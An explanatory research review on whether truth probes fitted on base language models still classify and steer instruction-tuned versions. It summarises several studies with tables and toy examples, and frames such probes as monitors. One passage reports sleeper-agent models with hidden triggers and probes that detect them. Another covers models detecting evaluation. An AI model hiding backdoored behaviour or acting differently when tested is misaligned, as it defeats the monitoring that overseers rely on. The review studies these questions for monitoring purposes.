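# Do truth probes transfer between a base language model and its instruction-tuned version?

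## What does it mean to move a truth probe to another version of a model?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true or false. Researchers usually fit a probe on one model, but open language models come in families. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trains it further into an assistant, and other groups often make their own versions from the same base. Someone with a probe that works on one member of the family may want to use it on another. Whether it works there depends on how the further training changes the model's activations.

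### The model and its versions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one token after one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta with eight billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 entries. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so it can reflect a whole sentence only at the sentence's last token or later.

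Post-training covers everything that happens to the model after pretraining. Four methods matter here:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example dialogues.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects people's preferences between answers, fits a scoring model to them, and trains the language model towards answers that score well.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preferences but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate scoring model.
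- Distillation trains the model on text that a stronger model wrote.

A tuned model has gone through one of these or several in sequence. For example, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version that has gone through SFT only and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the assistant Meta released.

### Building a truth probe

The standard example comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), and several later studies reuse its statements. Its simplest dataset has 1,496 statements, half true and half false, all of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]".

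The first step is to choose which layer and token to probe. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended by asking whether the false statement that Chicago is in Canada was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, had a strong effect, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. They chose to probe this model at layer 15, at the full stop.

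Next, researchers run every statement through the model and record the activation x at that layer and token, together with a label y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Marks and Tegmark also subtract the dataset's average activation, so that the data are centred on zero. Researchers then choose a direction in the 5,120-dimensional space of activations and score each statement by how far its activation lies along that direction.

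The mass-mean probe takes the difference between two averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with score p(x) = σ(θ·x)

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁻ that of the false ones, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. There is nothing to optimise. Logistic regression gives a score of nearly the same form,

p(x) = σ(w·x + b),

but finds the weights w and the offset b by search, minimising the error −Σ[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] over the training statements, usually with a penalty on large weights. With either method one then scores statements that were not in the training set; Marks and Tegmark held back 20 per cent.

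Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions from the same data. Suppose the model also represents how famous a city is, along a direction that leans partly towards the truth direction. If famous cities appear equally often in true and false statements, fame cancels out of the difference of means, so θ still points along the truth direction, but fame adds noise to the score. Logistic regression tilts w until fame no longer affects the score, so w separates the statements better but no longer points along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark offer a corrected mass-mean probe, σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. It tilts the decision boundary in the same way but keeps θ as the estimate of the truth direction. They prove that Σ⁻¹θ is the logistic-regression direction when data is unlimited and both classes have equal covariance.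 A model's "truth direction" therefore depends partly on the method used to find it, and a comparison between two models has to use the same method on both.

"Truth" here means the factual truth of a simple, uncontroversial declarative sentence, not honesty or correctly answering a question. Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes only pick up how probable the text is. They trained probes on likely and unlikely text that had no factual content, and those probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. They could not rule out that truth probes detect something closely related to truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed, and this limitation still applies when a probe is moved to another model.

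### Frozen probes and own probes

Moving a truth probe means fitting it on one model's activations and applying it, unchanged, to another model's activations for the same kind of statement at the same layer and token. A probe used this way is called a frozen probe. Transfer is forward when the probe moves from the base model to the tuned model, and backward when it moves the other way. The natural baseline is a probe fitted on the second model's own activations with the same data. If both probes do badly, the move did not cause the frozen probe's poor performance.

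Many studies report the result as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy, the share of statements on the correct side of a fixed threshold, also depends on whether the threshold still suits the new model's scores.

"Transfer" can also mean fitting a probe on one dataset and testing it on another within a single model, as in all of Marks and Tegmark's transfer experiments. Du and colleagues change both the dataset and the model, fitting on five datasets in the base model and testing on a sixth in the tuned one. The two kinds of transfer can interact, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes generalise between kinds of falsehood differently in base models than in chat models.

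A frozen probe might not work on another model at all, because it is a list of weights, one per activation coordinate, and the coordinates of two separately trained models are unrelated. Often the number of coordinates differs too. For example, activations have 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Post-training, however, starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them, so the tuned model has the same layers and width, and each coordinate starts post-training with the role it had in the base model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, relies on this correspondence to join the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its tuned version without a translation step, and the joined models still produce fluent text. The correspondence also extends to individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. *The Truth Stays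 in the Family* (2026) scores heads for truthfulness in a base model and applies those scores to the same heads in models fine-tuned from it.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), a study of probes for harmful requests rather than truth, cites work by Anthropic researchers who trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. The researchers found directions in the models' activations that detect the trigger. These directions worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals as long as they shared a base model, but did not work from one base model to another.

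Common ancestry makes transfer possible without guaranteeing it. Nothing in SFT or RLHF rewards a model for keeping truth where a probe expects it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A claim that a truth direction "survives" post-training can mean any of the following:

1. Does the frozen probe still separate true statements from false ones in the tuned model?
2. Are the base model's truth direction and the tuned model's own truth direction parallel?
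3. Does adding the base direction to the tuned model's activations still change its answers from FALSE to TRUE?
4. Can a probe fitted afresh on the tuned model find truth there at all?

A toy model with two coordinates shows how different tests of transfer can disagree. In the base model, let true statements cluster tightly around (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0). The truth direction is then (2, 0), and the probe classifies a statement as true if its first coordinate is above zero. Now let post-training move the clusters to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let the later layers of the tuned model use only the second coordinate to produce an answer. The frozen probe classifies as well as before, because the first coordinates have not changed. The tuned model's truth direction is (2, 2), at 45 degrees to the old one. Steering with the old direction fails, because adding (2, 0) to a false statement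 moves it from (−1, −1) to (1, −1). The second coordinate is unchanged, so the model still answers FALSE. A new probe trained on the tuned model works perfectly. The table adds two other ways post-training could have moved the clusters.

| Centres of true and false statements after post-training | Coordinate that sets the answer | Frozen probe | Angle to base direction | Base direction steers? | Own probe |
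|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | second | AUC near 1 | 45° | no | works |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | second | AUC 0.5 | 90° | no | works |
| (4, 0) and (2, 0) | first, with a cut-off at 3 | AUC near 1, but calls everything true | 0° | yes | works |

If the clusters of true and false statements coincided in the other version of the model, a probe trained on that version would fail too. Only then could we conclude that a linear probe can no longer separate true statements from false ones at that layer.

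The bottom row of the table matters in practice because studies differ in what they hold fixed. Tsatsos keeps both the scaling and the probe weights from the base model, so a shift in all the activations can make the probe less accurate. Laubrock rescales each model's activations by that model's own mean and spread before applying the probe, which removes such shifts and tests only the probe's direction. A good result under Laubrock's procedure is therefore weaker evidence that an old probe will work unchanged on a new model than a good result under Tsatsos's.

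Even within a single real model, two probes can classify about equally well but differ greatly in how well they steer. Marks and Tegmark fitted a logistic-regression probe and a mass-mean probe on the city statements in LLaMA-2-13B, and the two classified statements about Spanish words about equally well. They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction 0.77.

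A probe can also decode the truth from a model that doesn't answer truthfully. With negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", Laubrock found that probes trained on each model recovered the truth at or near ceiling accuracy, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. A tuned model that answers better than its base may therefore differ only in how it uses information the base already had. Du and colleagues measure the angle between the models' directions, the frozen probe's accuracy and the steering effect separately. All three results support transfer for truth, but not for the direction that governs refusals.

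### Reading another model's text is a different test

Some results that sound like probe transfer instead concern how well a detector works on text written by other models. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for invented names, dates and citations on five instruction-tuned models, combining a linear probe with small trainable additions to each model's weights. They then tested each detector on text written by the other four models. Its AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on text from its own model.

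In that experiment, the Mistral detector judges a passage written by Llama by running it through Mistral and using Mistral's activations. Llama contributes only the text, so the result would be the same if a person had typed the passage. The result therefore bears on whether a detector built on one model can recognise errors in another model's text, but it doesn't show whether Llama's internals resemble Mistral's. Obeso and colleagues also trained a detector for Mistral on annotated text from Llama and lost at most 0.02 AUC, but they moved only the training data between models and fitted the detector anew. A frozen probe in the sense used here takes its input from the second model's own activations.

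### Why transfer matters

The practical reason to move a probe is to avoid training a new one for every release. Each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied gained at least two successors within months. If probes don't transfer, anyone who uses them to monitor such models has to assemble labelled examples, extract activations and fit a new probe each time. This takes an afternoon for a list of cities, but it becomes a burden when labels are expensive or when an auditor has to cover many models at once.

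Testing transfer is also scientifically useful, because if a direction found in the base model still separates true from false after post-training, then the model already had that separation before anyone trained it to be a helpful or honest assistant. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way in which plain text prediction could produce it. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text will predict the next words better. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts, then learned over a much longer stretch of training to separate true from false along a line. The paper reports a matching pattern in pretrained language models, though the step-by-step account comes from the toy model.

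## Does a truth probe trained on the base model work on the tuned model?

A truth probe trained on the base model works on the tuned model for short factual statements. In the most direct test, Du and colleagues fitted mass-mean probes on two base models, applied them unchanged to tuned versions, and compared them with probes fitted on the tuned versions. Averaged over six sets of statements, the base model's probe was slightly more accurate than the tuned model's own probe in all three tuned models they tabulated. There is less evidence for harder sentences, and the study has important gaps.

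### The test on Llama and Mistral

Du and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SFT-only model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which was trained on an open collection of example dialogues called Tulu 3. The second family consisted of the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its Instruct version.

The six datasets cover which countries cities are in, what Spanish words mean, where inventors lived, animal classes, chemical element symbols, and assorted scientific facts. Typical false statements are "The tuna is a mammal" and "Platinum has the symbol La". The researchers chose where to probe using the same kind of activation-swapping experiment as Marks and Tegmark. They chose the last token, at layer 12 for all the Llama models and layer 13 for Mistral.

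They then fitted the mass-mean probe on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. The frozen probe is therefore always tested on both a new model and a new kind of statement. The own probe is tested on a new kind of statement but the same model, so it is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of changing the model. The table gives the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent.

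| Test set | Statements in set | Base probe on base model | Own probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct | Change from own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and country | 1,496 | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 | +1.26 |
| Spanish words | 354 | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 | +3.76 |
| Inventors | 406 | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 | +3.45 |
| Animal classes | 164 | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 | −2.29 |
| Element symbols | 186 | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 | −1.05 |
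| Scientific facts | 561 | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 | −1.61 |

The frozen probe scores higher than the probe trained on the tuned model on three sets and lower on the other three, by at most 2.29 points. On the SFT model, it scores higher on five of the six sets, with differences ranging from −0.37 to +2.15 points. On Mistral Instruct, it scores higher on four sets, with the largest gains on Spanish words (4.72 points) and element symbols (4.32 points), and lower on two, by 0.08 and 0.16 points. The averages over the six sets are as follows:

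| Tuned model | Base probe on base model | Own probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model | Mean change from own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 SFT | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct | 89.5 | 92.7 | 93.2 | +0.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | 86.3 | 87.2 | 89.0 | +1.9 |

The base probe also does better on the tuned models than on the model it came from. The gain is largest on the city statements, where it correctly classifies 81 per cent of the base model's activations and 96 per cent of Llama Instruct's. Post-training may have pushed true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction. Alternatively, the two groups may already have been well separated in the base model but poorly positioned relative to the probe's cut-off at zero, and post-training happened to shift them to a better position. AUC could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper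 reports only accuracies.

The good accuracies Du and colleagues report show that the probe's direction transfers, but it is hard to tell whether its cut-off does too. Marks and Tegmark subtract the average activation before probing, and Du and colleagues don't mention whether they do. A mass-mean probe has no offset that could be reset for the new model, so if they didn't centre the activations, the cut-off seems to have transferred as well. If they centred each model's activations on its own average, the accuracies are much weaker evidence that it did.

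Du and colleagues also compared the truth directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. They plot the values for two truth datasets as a heat map and describe the base, SFT and Instruct directions as remarkably similar. But the base model's refusal direction had very low similarity to the refusal directions of both tuned models.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives exact figures for a different property, whether a model detects that it is being tested. In the OLMo models, the base direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the post-trained directions at 7 billion parameters (an angle of about 44 degrees) and 0.83 at 32 billion (about 34 degrees). The directions from the three post-trained versions had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other, so most of the change in direction for this property had happened by the end of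 supervised fine-tuning.

A high cosine between two probes' directions is weaker evidence of transfer than the accuracy tables. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites earlier work in which this cosine correlated only moderately (0.59) with how well a truth probe for one task did on another.

### How a borrowed probe can beat a native one

A probe trained on the base model can classify the tuned model's activations better than a probe trained on the tuned model itself. Training on the tuned model's activations is an advantage for the kinds of statement in the training set, but the test statements here are of a new kind.

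Suppose two coordinates in the tuned model differ between true and false statements in the five training sets. The first reflects truth, and the second reflects something that merely correlates with truth in those sets, such as how familiar the pairing of words is. True statements centre on (1, 1) and false ones on (−1, −1), with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The tuned model's own mass-mean direction is then (2, 2).

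In the sixth dataset the second coordinate carries no information, so the centres are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The tuned model's own probe still gives that coordinate full weight, which adds noise to its score, and it classifies 76 per cent of statements correctly. Suppose the frozen probe comes from a base model in which only the first coordinate separated true from false statements in the training sets. Its direction is (2, 0), and it classifies 84 per cent correctly on the same activations. On new statements from the five training sets, the own probe does better, with 92 per cent correct against 84 per cent for the frozen probe.

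If post-training adds features that track truth on some topics but not others, a probe trained on the base model can't have learned to rely on them. Nobody has shown that this explains the gains in Llama and Mistral, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers some indirect support. It reports that probes for sycophantic falsehoods generalise better and resemble other truth probes more closely in base models than in chat models.

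The tables therefore don't show how much worse the base model's probe does than the tuned model's own probe on statements like those in the training sets. To measure that, one would hold back some statements from the five training sets and test both probes on them in the tuned model. In the toy example, the tuned model's own probe does better on these held-out statements.

### Weak points in the study

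The differences between frozen and own probes are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. If each test used the whole dataset, the frozen probe's largest loss, on animal classes, is about four statements out of 164. Across the three tuned models, the frozen probe does better in 12 of 18 comparisons. If the two kinds of probe were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same base probes are used for both Llama descendants. The results make a large average loss from frozen probes unlikely on statements of this kind, but they don't show that frozen probes are better than own probes.

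The statements are simple, and both probes score above 95 per cent on several sets, so a loss would be hard to detect there. The scientific facts set has the most varied sentences (for example, "Cacti store water in their ears"), and every probe does worse on it. Even on this set, the frozen probe loses only 1.61 points on Llama Instruct and gains slightly on the other two models.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built harder pairs of statements, in which the false version swaps in an answer that is true of someone else. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" becomes "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". On these pairs, a probe that reads every layer and is trained on a million labels reaches an AUC of about 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 base model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.94 on the largest (72 billion). Moving a frozen probe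 between a base and a tuned model on such pairs would be a more demanding test than any in the tables above.

A bigger worry is that Du and colleagues dropped a Mistral model, so their result for "all three tuned models" covers only the models they kept. They first included this version, which had supervised fine-tuning only, but removed it because its performance on the probe datasets was at the level of random guessing. They don't make clear whether the probes or the model's answers were at chance. Yet in their earlier activation-swapping experiments, they report that the same model did well on the city and Spanish-word statements and had trouble only with negated Spanish ones. If the model could judge the city statements but the probes could not, the results leave out a case where post-training spoiled the linear separation at the chosen layer.

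The paper also contradicts itself about the prompts. The main text describes a prompt with four worked examples, two true and two false, followed by the statement to classify. The appendix says that the researchers found the truth direction using bare statements, with no examples. The two set-ups could measure different things, because only the first prompts the model to classify the statement. After four examples that each end with "This statement is: TRUE" or "FALSE", the model is about to output its own answer, and the last activation may already contain it. A probe could then succeed by reading that answer.

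*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that contain only the bare sentence with prompts that put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before it. For Llama and Mistral, if the prompts contained examples, part of the rise from 81 to 96 per cent on cities may only reflect that Instruct models are better at answering TRUE or FALSE.

The truth prompts are plain text. Du and colleagues put the tuned models' prompts into each model's official chat format for the refusal experiments, but they describe no such step for the truth experiments. A monitor on a deployed assistant, by contrast, would read activations from a conversation.

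The facts in the probe tests also had no particular connection with the post-training data. The researchers extracted 100 facts from the Tulu 3 dialogues and had GPT-4o write a false counterpart for each, but they used these 200 statements only to study where models store knowledge. We therefore don't know whether a frozen probe works as well on facts from the tuned model's post-training data.

The paper concludes that truth probes can transfer both ways, but its probe tables only cover transfer from the base model to the tuned model. The steering experiments also only apply the base model's direction to the tuned models.

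### A probe moved to a model trained to judge truth

An earlier experiment found that a frozen probe can improve after the model is trained further. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single flat boundary, or hyperplane, could separate correct from incorrect text across many tasks. Their main model, Llama-2-7B-chat, was already tuned, so the experiment tests a move from one tuned model to a more heavily tuned one.

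Their data went beyond single-sentence facts. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and paired correct answers with wrong ones, some of which GPT-4-turbo wrote to be convincing. They trained on 41 datasets and tested on the other 8, which involved answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing sentences.

The probe also read a different part of the model, the outputs of selected attention heads. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each of Llama-2-7B-chat's 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), picked the best one or few for each dataset, and joined those heads' outputs into one vector. In their tests, this scored at least three points higher than using the residual stream.

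They then fine-tuned a copy of the whole model to judge whether text was truthful, using the same training data as the probe. The fine-tuned copy answered correctly 77.67 per cent of the time on the test tasks. When they applied the old hyperplanes to its activations without refitting, accuracy rose:

| Probe from Llama-2-7B-chat | On the original model | On the fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.24 | 75.16 |
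| Mass-mean | 70.47 | 74.46 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the copy's activations had become easier to separate along a line. That is plausible, but the fine-tuning was unusually favourable to the probe because it rewarded the model for telling correct text from incorrect text, the same task the probe performs, on the same examples. The simplest way for the model to improve may have been to strengthen a distinction it already made.

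The experiment is still informative, because fine-tuning could have replaced the old direction with a new one, and it didn't do so enough to hurt the probe. However, no probe was fitted on the fine-tuned copy, so we can't tell whether 75 per cent is the most a linear probe could get or whether refitting would have done better.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues tested how well a probe works on new datasets within one model. They trained a logistic-regression probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 82.28 per cent on new questions from that set and 54.44 per cent on the eight other datasets. This loss of 28 points is more than ten times the worst loss in the Llama and Mistral tables. So for someone choosing a probe to reuse, the variety of statements it was trained on may matter more than whether it came from the base or the tuned model.

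### Values that the tuned model declines to state

In the experiments so far, the tuned model answers when asked whether a statement is true. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) studies questions that the tuned model normally refuses to answer, such as what a country's average IQ is or how common substance abuse is in an occupation. It uses base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2, at 2 and 9 billion parameters, and of Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI.

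First they asked the base model for each value and recorded the number it gave. Then they gave the base model a neutral sentence, "This document describes [entity]", with the name of a country, occupation, political figure or invented person filled in. They recorded the activation at the last token. The sentence doesn't mention IQ or drugs, so the probe can use only what the model represents about the entity without being asked. They fitted the probe by ridge regression, which predicts a number rather than a yes or no:

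ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

Each row of A is the activation for one entity, y lists the base model's answers, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. To test transfer, they gave the tuned model the same neutral sentence, applied ŵ to its activations, and compared the predictions with the answers they had obtained from the tuned model despite its refusals.

For many attributes of countries and occupations, the frozen probe predicted those answers about as well as a probe fitted on the tuned model, with the best results for countries. For political figures and invented names, the frozen probe was often much worse. In many of those cases the probe fitted on the tuned model also did badly, so the switch between models doesn't fully explain the frozen probe's poor results.

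The labels in this experiment are the models' own answers, and Shrivastava and Holtzman stress that many of the attributes are ill-defined or impossible to measure reliably. The probe therefore predicts a model's answers, whether or not they have any basis, and is not a truth probe.

Using model answers as labels also makes failures ambiguous. A frozen probe is trained on the base model's answers but tested on the tuned model's. If post-training changed the answer about a politician, the probe would get it wrong even if every activation had stayed the same. To separate changed answers from changed activations, one could also compare the probe's predictions on the tuned model with the base model's answers. If they matched, the old information would still be there and only the answers would have changed.

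The measure of success is also lenient. Pearson correlation ignores scale and offset, so it can be 1 even if every prediction is twice the answer or 50 points too high. Shrivastava and Holtzman also report the best layer for each probe, which makes the results look somewhat better. But their experiment covers three model pairs, uses a prompt unrelated to the question, and includes cases that fail. It suggests that a base probe can still read a model's associations after post-training has made the model refuse to state them.

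### Other evidence from related models

*The Truth Stays in the Family* transfers the probes' accuracy scores, not the probes themselves, from a base model to a tuned one. The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head of the base model to distinguish answers that fit a given text from answers that did not. Each probe's validation accuracy became its head's score. They then amplified the high-scoring heads in the tuned model by multiplying each head's output by 1 + λ·norm(S), where S is the head's score from the base model, norm rescales it, and λ sets the strength.

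The test was HaluEval, a benchmark in which the model has to tell factual answers from made-up ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 34.90 to 37.35 per cent with scores from its base model. The accuracy of Vicuna-7B, a chat model made from Llama-2-7B, rose from 38.89 to 48.47 per cent with its base model's scores, but was only 38.53 per cent with its own.

These results fit the idea that the same heads matter before and after post-training, but they are hard to interpret as evidence about truth. Both models stayed below 50 per cent on a two-way judgement. Vicuna's recall rose from 9 to 69 per cent, so its improvement may come largely from giving one of the two answers far more often.

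A natural control is to test a probe on a model that doesn't share a base with the one it was trained on. *CHORD* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, whose activations have the same number of entries. Three types of trained hallucination detector worked well on the model they were trained on but fell close to chance on the other two, so having activations of the same size is not enough for a detector to transfer. Du and colleagues have no such control, and detecting hallucinations is harder than judging simple statements. Still, the contrast supports the view that their frozen probes worked because the models shared a base.

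*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that linear probes and more elaborate hallucination detectors scored near chance outside the data they were trained on. If a probe already fails on new text in its own model, there is little to gain from transferring it to another. A frozen probe that works on the tuned model for sentences about cities and elements may still miss invented details in a long answer.

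Frozen and refitted probes can also give different results within a single model family. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed OLMo-2-7B from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final Instruct version. Their probes decoded which of several items a prompt had paired with a given name, rather than whether a statement was true. Over post-training, the accuracy of a probe fitted once and then frozen changed differently from that of a probe refitted at each stage, so the frozen probe's score did not reliably show how well a linear probe could still decode this property.

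## Can the base model's truth direction steer the tuned model, and does transfer run backwards?

A probe shows that a direction separates true statements from false ones. To test whether the model uses that direction, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations and check whether its answer changes. Truth directions from base models steer tuned models about as well as the tuned models' own directions do. There is much less evidence for transfer from tuned models to base models.

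### How steering works

Du and colleagues gave each model four example statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:". As the model processed the prompt, they changed the activation h at the last token to

h̃ = h + λt

Here t is the mass-mean truth direction, and λ is +1 to push towards TRUE or −1 to push towards FALSE. They did this at layers 8 to 12 in the Llama models and 8 to 13 in Mistral. As in their classification tests, they computed t from five datasets and tested it on the sixth.

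They score the result with a measure they call the Intervention Effect. Let P be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements, so that P is 1 if the model is certain of TRUE every time and −1 if it is certain of FALSE. For false statements pushed towards TRUE,

effect = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

For true statements pushed towards FALSE, the target is −1, so the denominator becomes −1 − P_before. In both cases, 0 means no change and 1 means complete certainty in the opposite answer.

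Suppose a model gives false statements a 5 per cent probability of TRUE and 95 per cent of FALSE, so P_before is −0.90. After steering, it gives 90 per cent to TRUE and 10 per cent to FALSE, so P_after is 0.80. P has risen by 1.70 out of a possible 1.90, so the effect is 0.89.

The measure doesn't give the share of answers that flipped. From the same starting point, an effect of 0.66 could mean that the model now gives TRUE a probability of about 68 per cent on every statement, or that 66 per cent of the answers flipped completely and the rest didn't change.

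### Results on Llama and Mistral

The table compares the tuned model's own direction with the base model's direction, both added to the tuned model.

| Test set | Llama SFT: own | Llama SFT: base | Llama Instruct: own | Llama Instruct: base | Mistral Instruct: own | Mistral Instruct: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and country | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Spanish words | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
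| Inventors | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Element symbols | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Scientific facts | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The base direction does better in 16 of the 18 comparisons, ties in one and does worse in one, and the gap is never more than 0.04. In one of two individual cases that Du and colleagues show, Llama Instruct labels "The city of Paris is in China" FALSE with certainty. With either direction added, it answers TRUE with a probability of 0.94.

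The base direction's small but consistent advantage may come from the length of its vector. The length of t doesn't affect classification with a cut-off at zero, but it does affect steering, because a longer vector changes the activations more. Du and colleagues don't report rescaling the two directions to the same length, so the base model's vector could steer slightly better because it is slightly longer, even if it doesn't point in a better direction.

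The size of the added vector also matters for interpreting the scores. A vector added at five layers in a row accumulates in the residual stream, and the total could be several times the normal distance between true and false statements. Laubrock takes more precautions in steering experiments on authorship and truth. He measures each shift in standard deviations and reports how many of the shifted activations stay within the range of real ones. He also compares each direction with 100 control directions, half random and half differences between random groups of texts. Du and colleagues' tables include no such control. An arbitrary vector is unlikely to produce effects of 0.8 on a new kind of statement, but a control would show how much of the effect is specific to truth.

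### What steering adds to classification, and what it leaves open

A frozen probe can classify well on a tuned model even if the model's later layers don't use the probe's direction. In Llama and Mistral, the later layers probably do use it, because steering along the base model's direction changes the tuned models' answers. The two models' directions need not be identical for steering to work, since a push only partly aligned with the tuned model's own direction still moves the activation some way along it.

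In the steering test, the model sees four examples and then gives a one-word verdict, in the same format, on a statement the researchers supply. The direction might represent the model's judgement of the statement or something closer to "answer TRUE here". One could distinguish these by steering the model to accept that Paris is in China and then asking which currency people use in Paris. Du and colleagues don't run this kind of test. The choice of training statements also matters, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that general truth directions steer poorly compared with more specific ones.

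Steering can also improve a model's score on a choice between two answers while seriously damaging the text it writes. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried to make Llama-2-7B answer questions from a supplied passage instead of from memory. When they added a vector to the residual stream at a fixed set of layers, the share of cases in which the model ranked the passage's answer above the remembered one rose from 50 to 81 per cent. But the share in which it wrote the passage's answer fell from 8 to 0.5 per cent. When asked when the film *Holes* came out, for example, the steered model wrote "Hol" over and over.

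That vector targeted hallucination rather than truth, and steering other parts of the model did much less damage. But Du and colleagues also steer the residual stream at several layers. They measure only the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE, so their results don't show whether the base direction could make a tuned model write more truthful answers, or even whether the steered model still writes fluently.

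### Patching one model's activations into the other

Du and colleagues ran only one experiment on facts in both directions. It uses activation patching, which Marks and Tegmark used to choose where to probe, but between two models. Du and colleagues save an activation from one model's run on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and put it in the corresponding place in the other model's run on "The city of Seattle is in France". They then measure log[P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)], which should rise if the saved activation carries the relevant fact in a form the second model can use.

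Patching from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's knowledge representations still work after post-training, but that post-training also develops new ones. They present the patching results as heat maps and give no success rates.

A two-coordinate example shows how patching could work from the base model to the tuned model but fail in reverse. In the base model, true statements sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and the later layers read only the first coordinate. In the tuned model, true statements sit at (0.2, 1) and false ones at (−0.2, −1), and the later layers read the sum of the two coordinates. Patching (1, 0) into the tuned model gives a sum of 1, so it answers TRUE. Patching (0.2, 1) into the base model gives a reading of only 0.2, which barely favours TRUE. A frozen base probe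 would still separate the tuned model's true and false statements if the noise were small, so a probe can transfer well even when backward patching fails.

The same failure could occur without any new representation of the facts. Suppose the tuned model's activations are (1, 5) for true statements and (−1, 5) for false ones, where the second coordinate reflects something unrelated, such as the style of the expected reply. The first coordinate still encodes truth as it did in the base model, but the base model's later layers have never received a 5 in the second coordinate and may produce nonsense. Patching in only the difference between the tuned model's true and false activations could distinguish the two explanations. The constant 5 would cancel out, so if this explanation is right, the base model should answer correctly. This test would steer the base model with the tuned model's truth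 direction, which Du and colleagues' steering tables don't cover.

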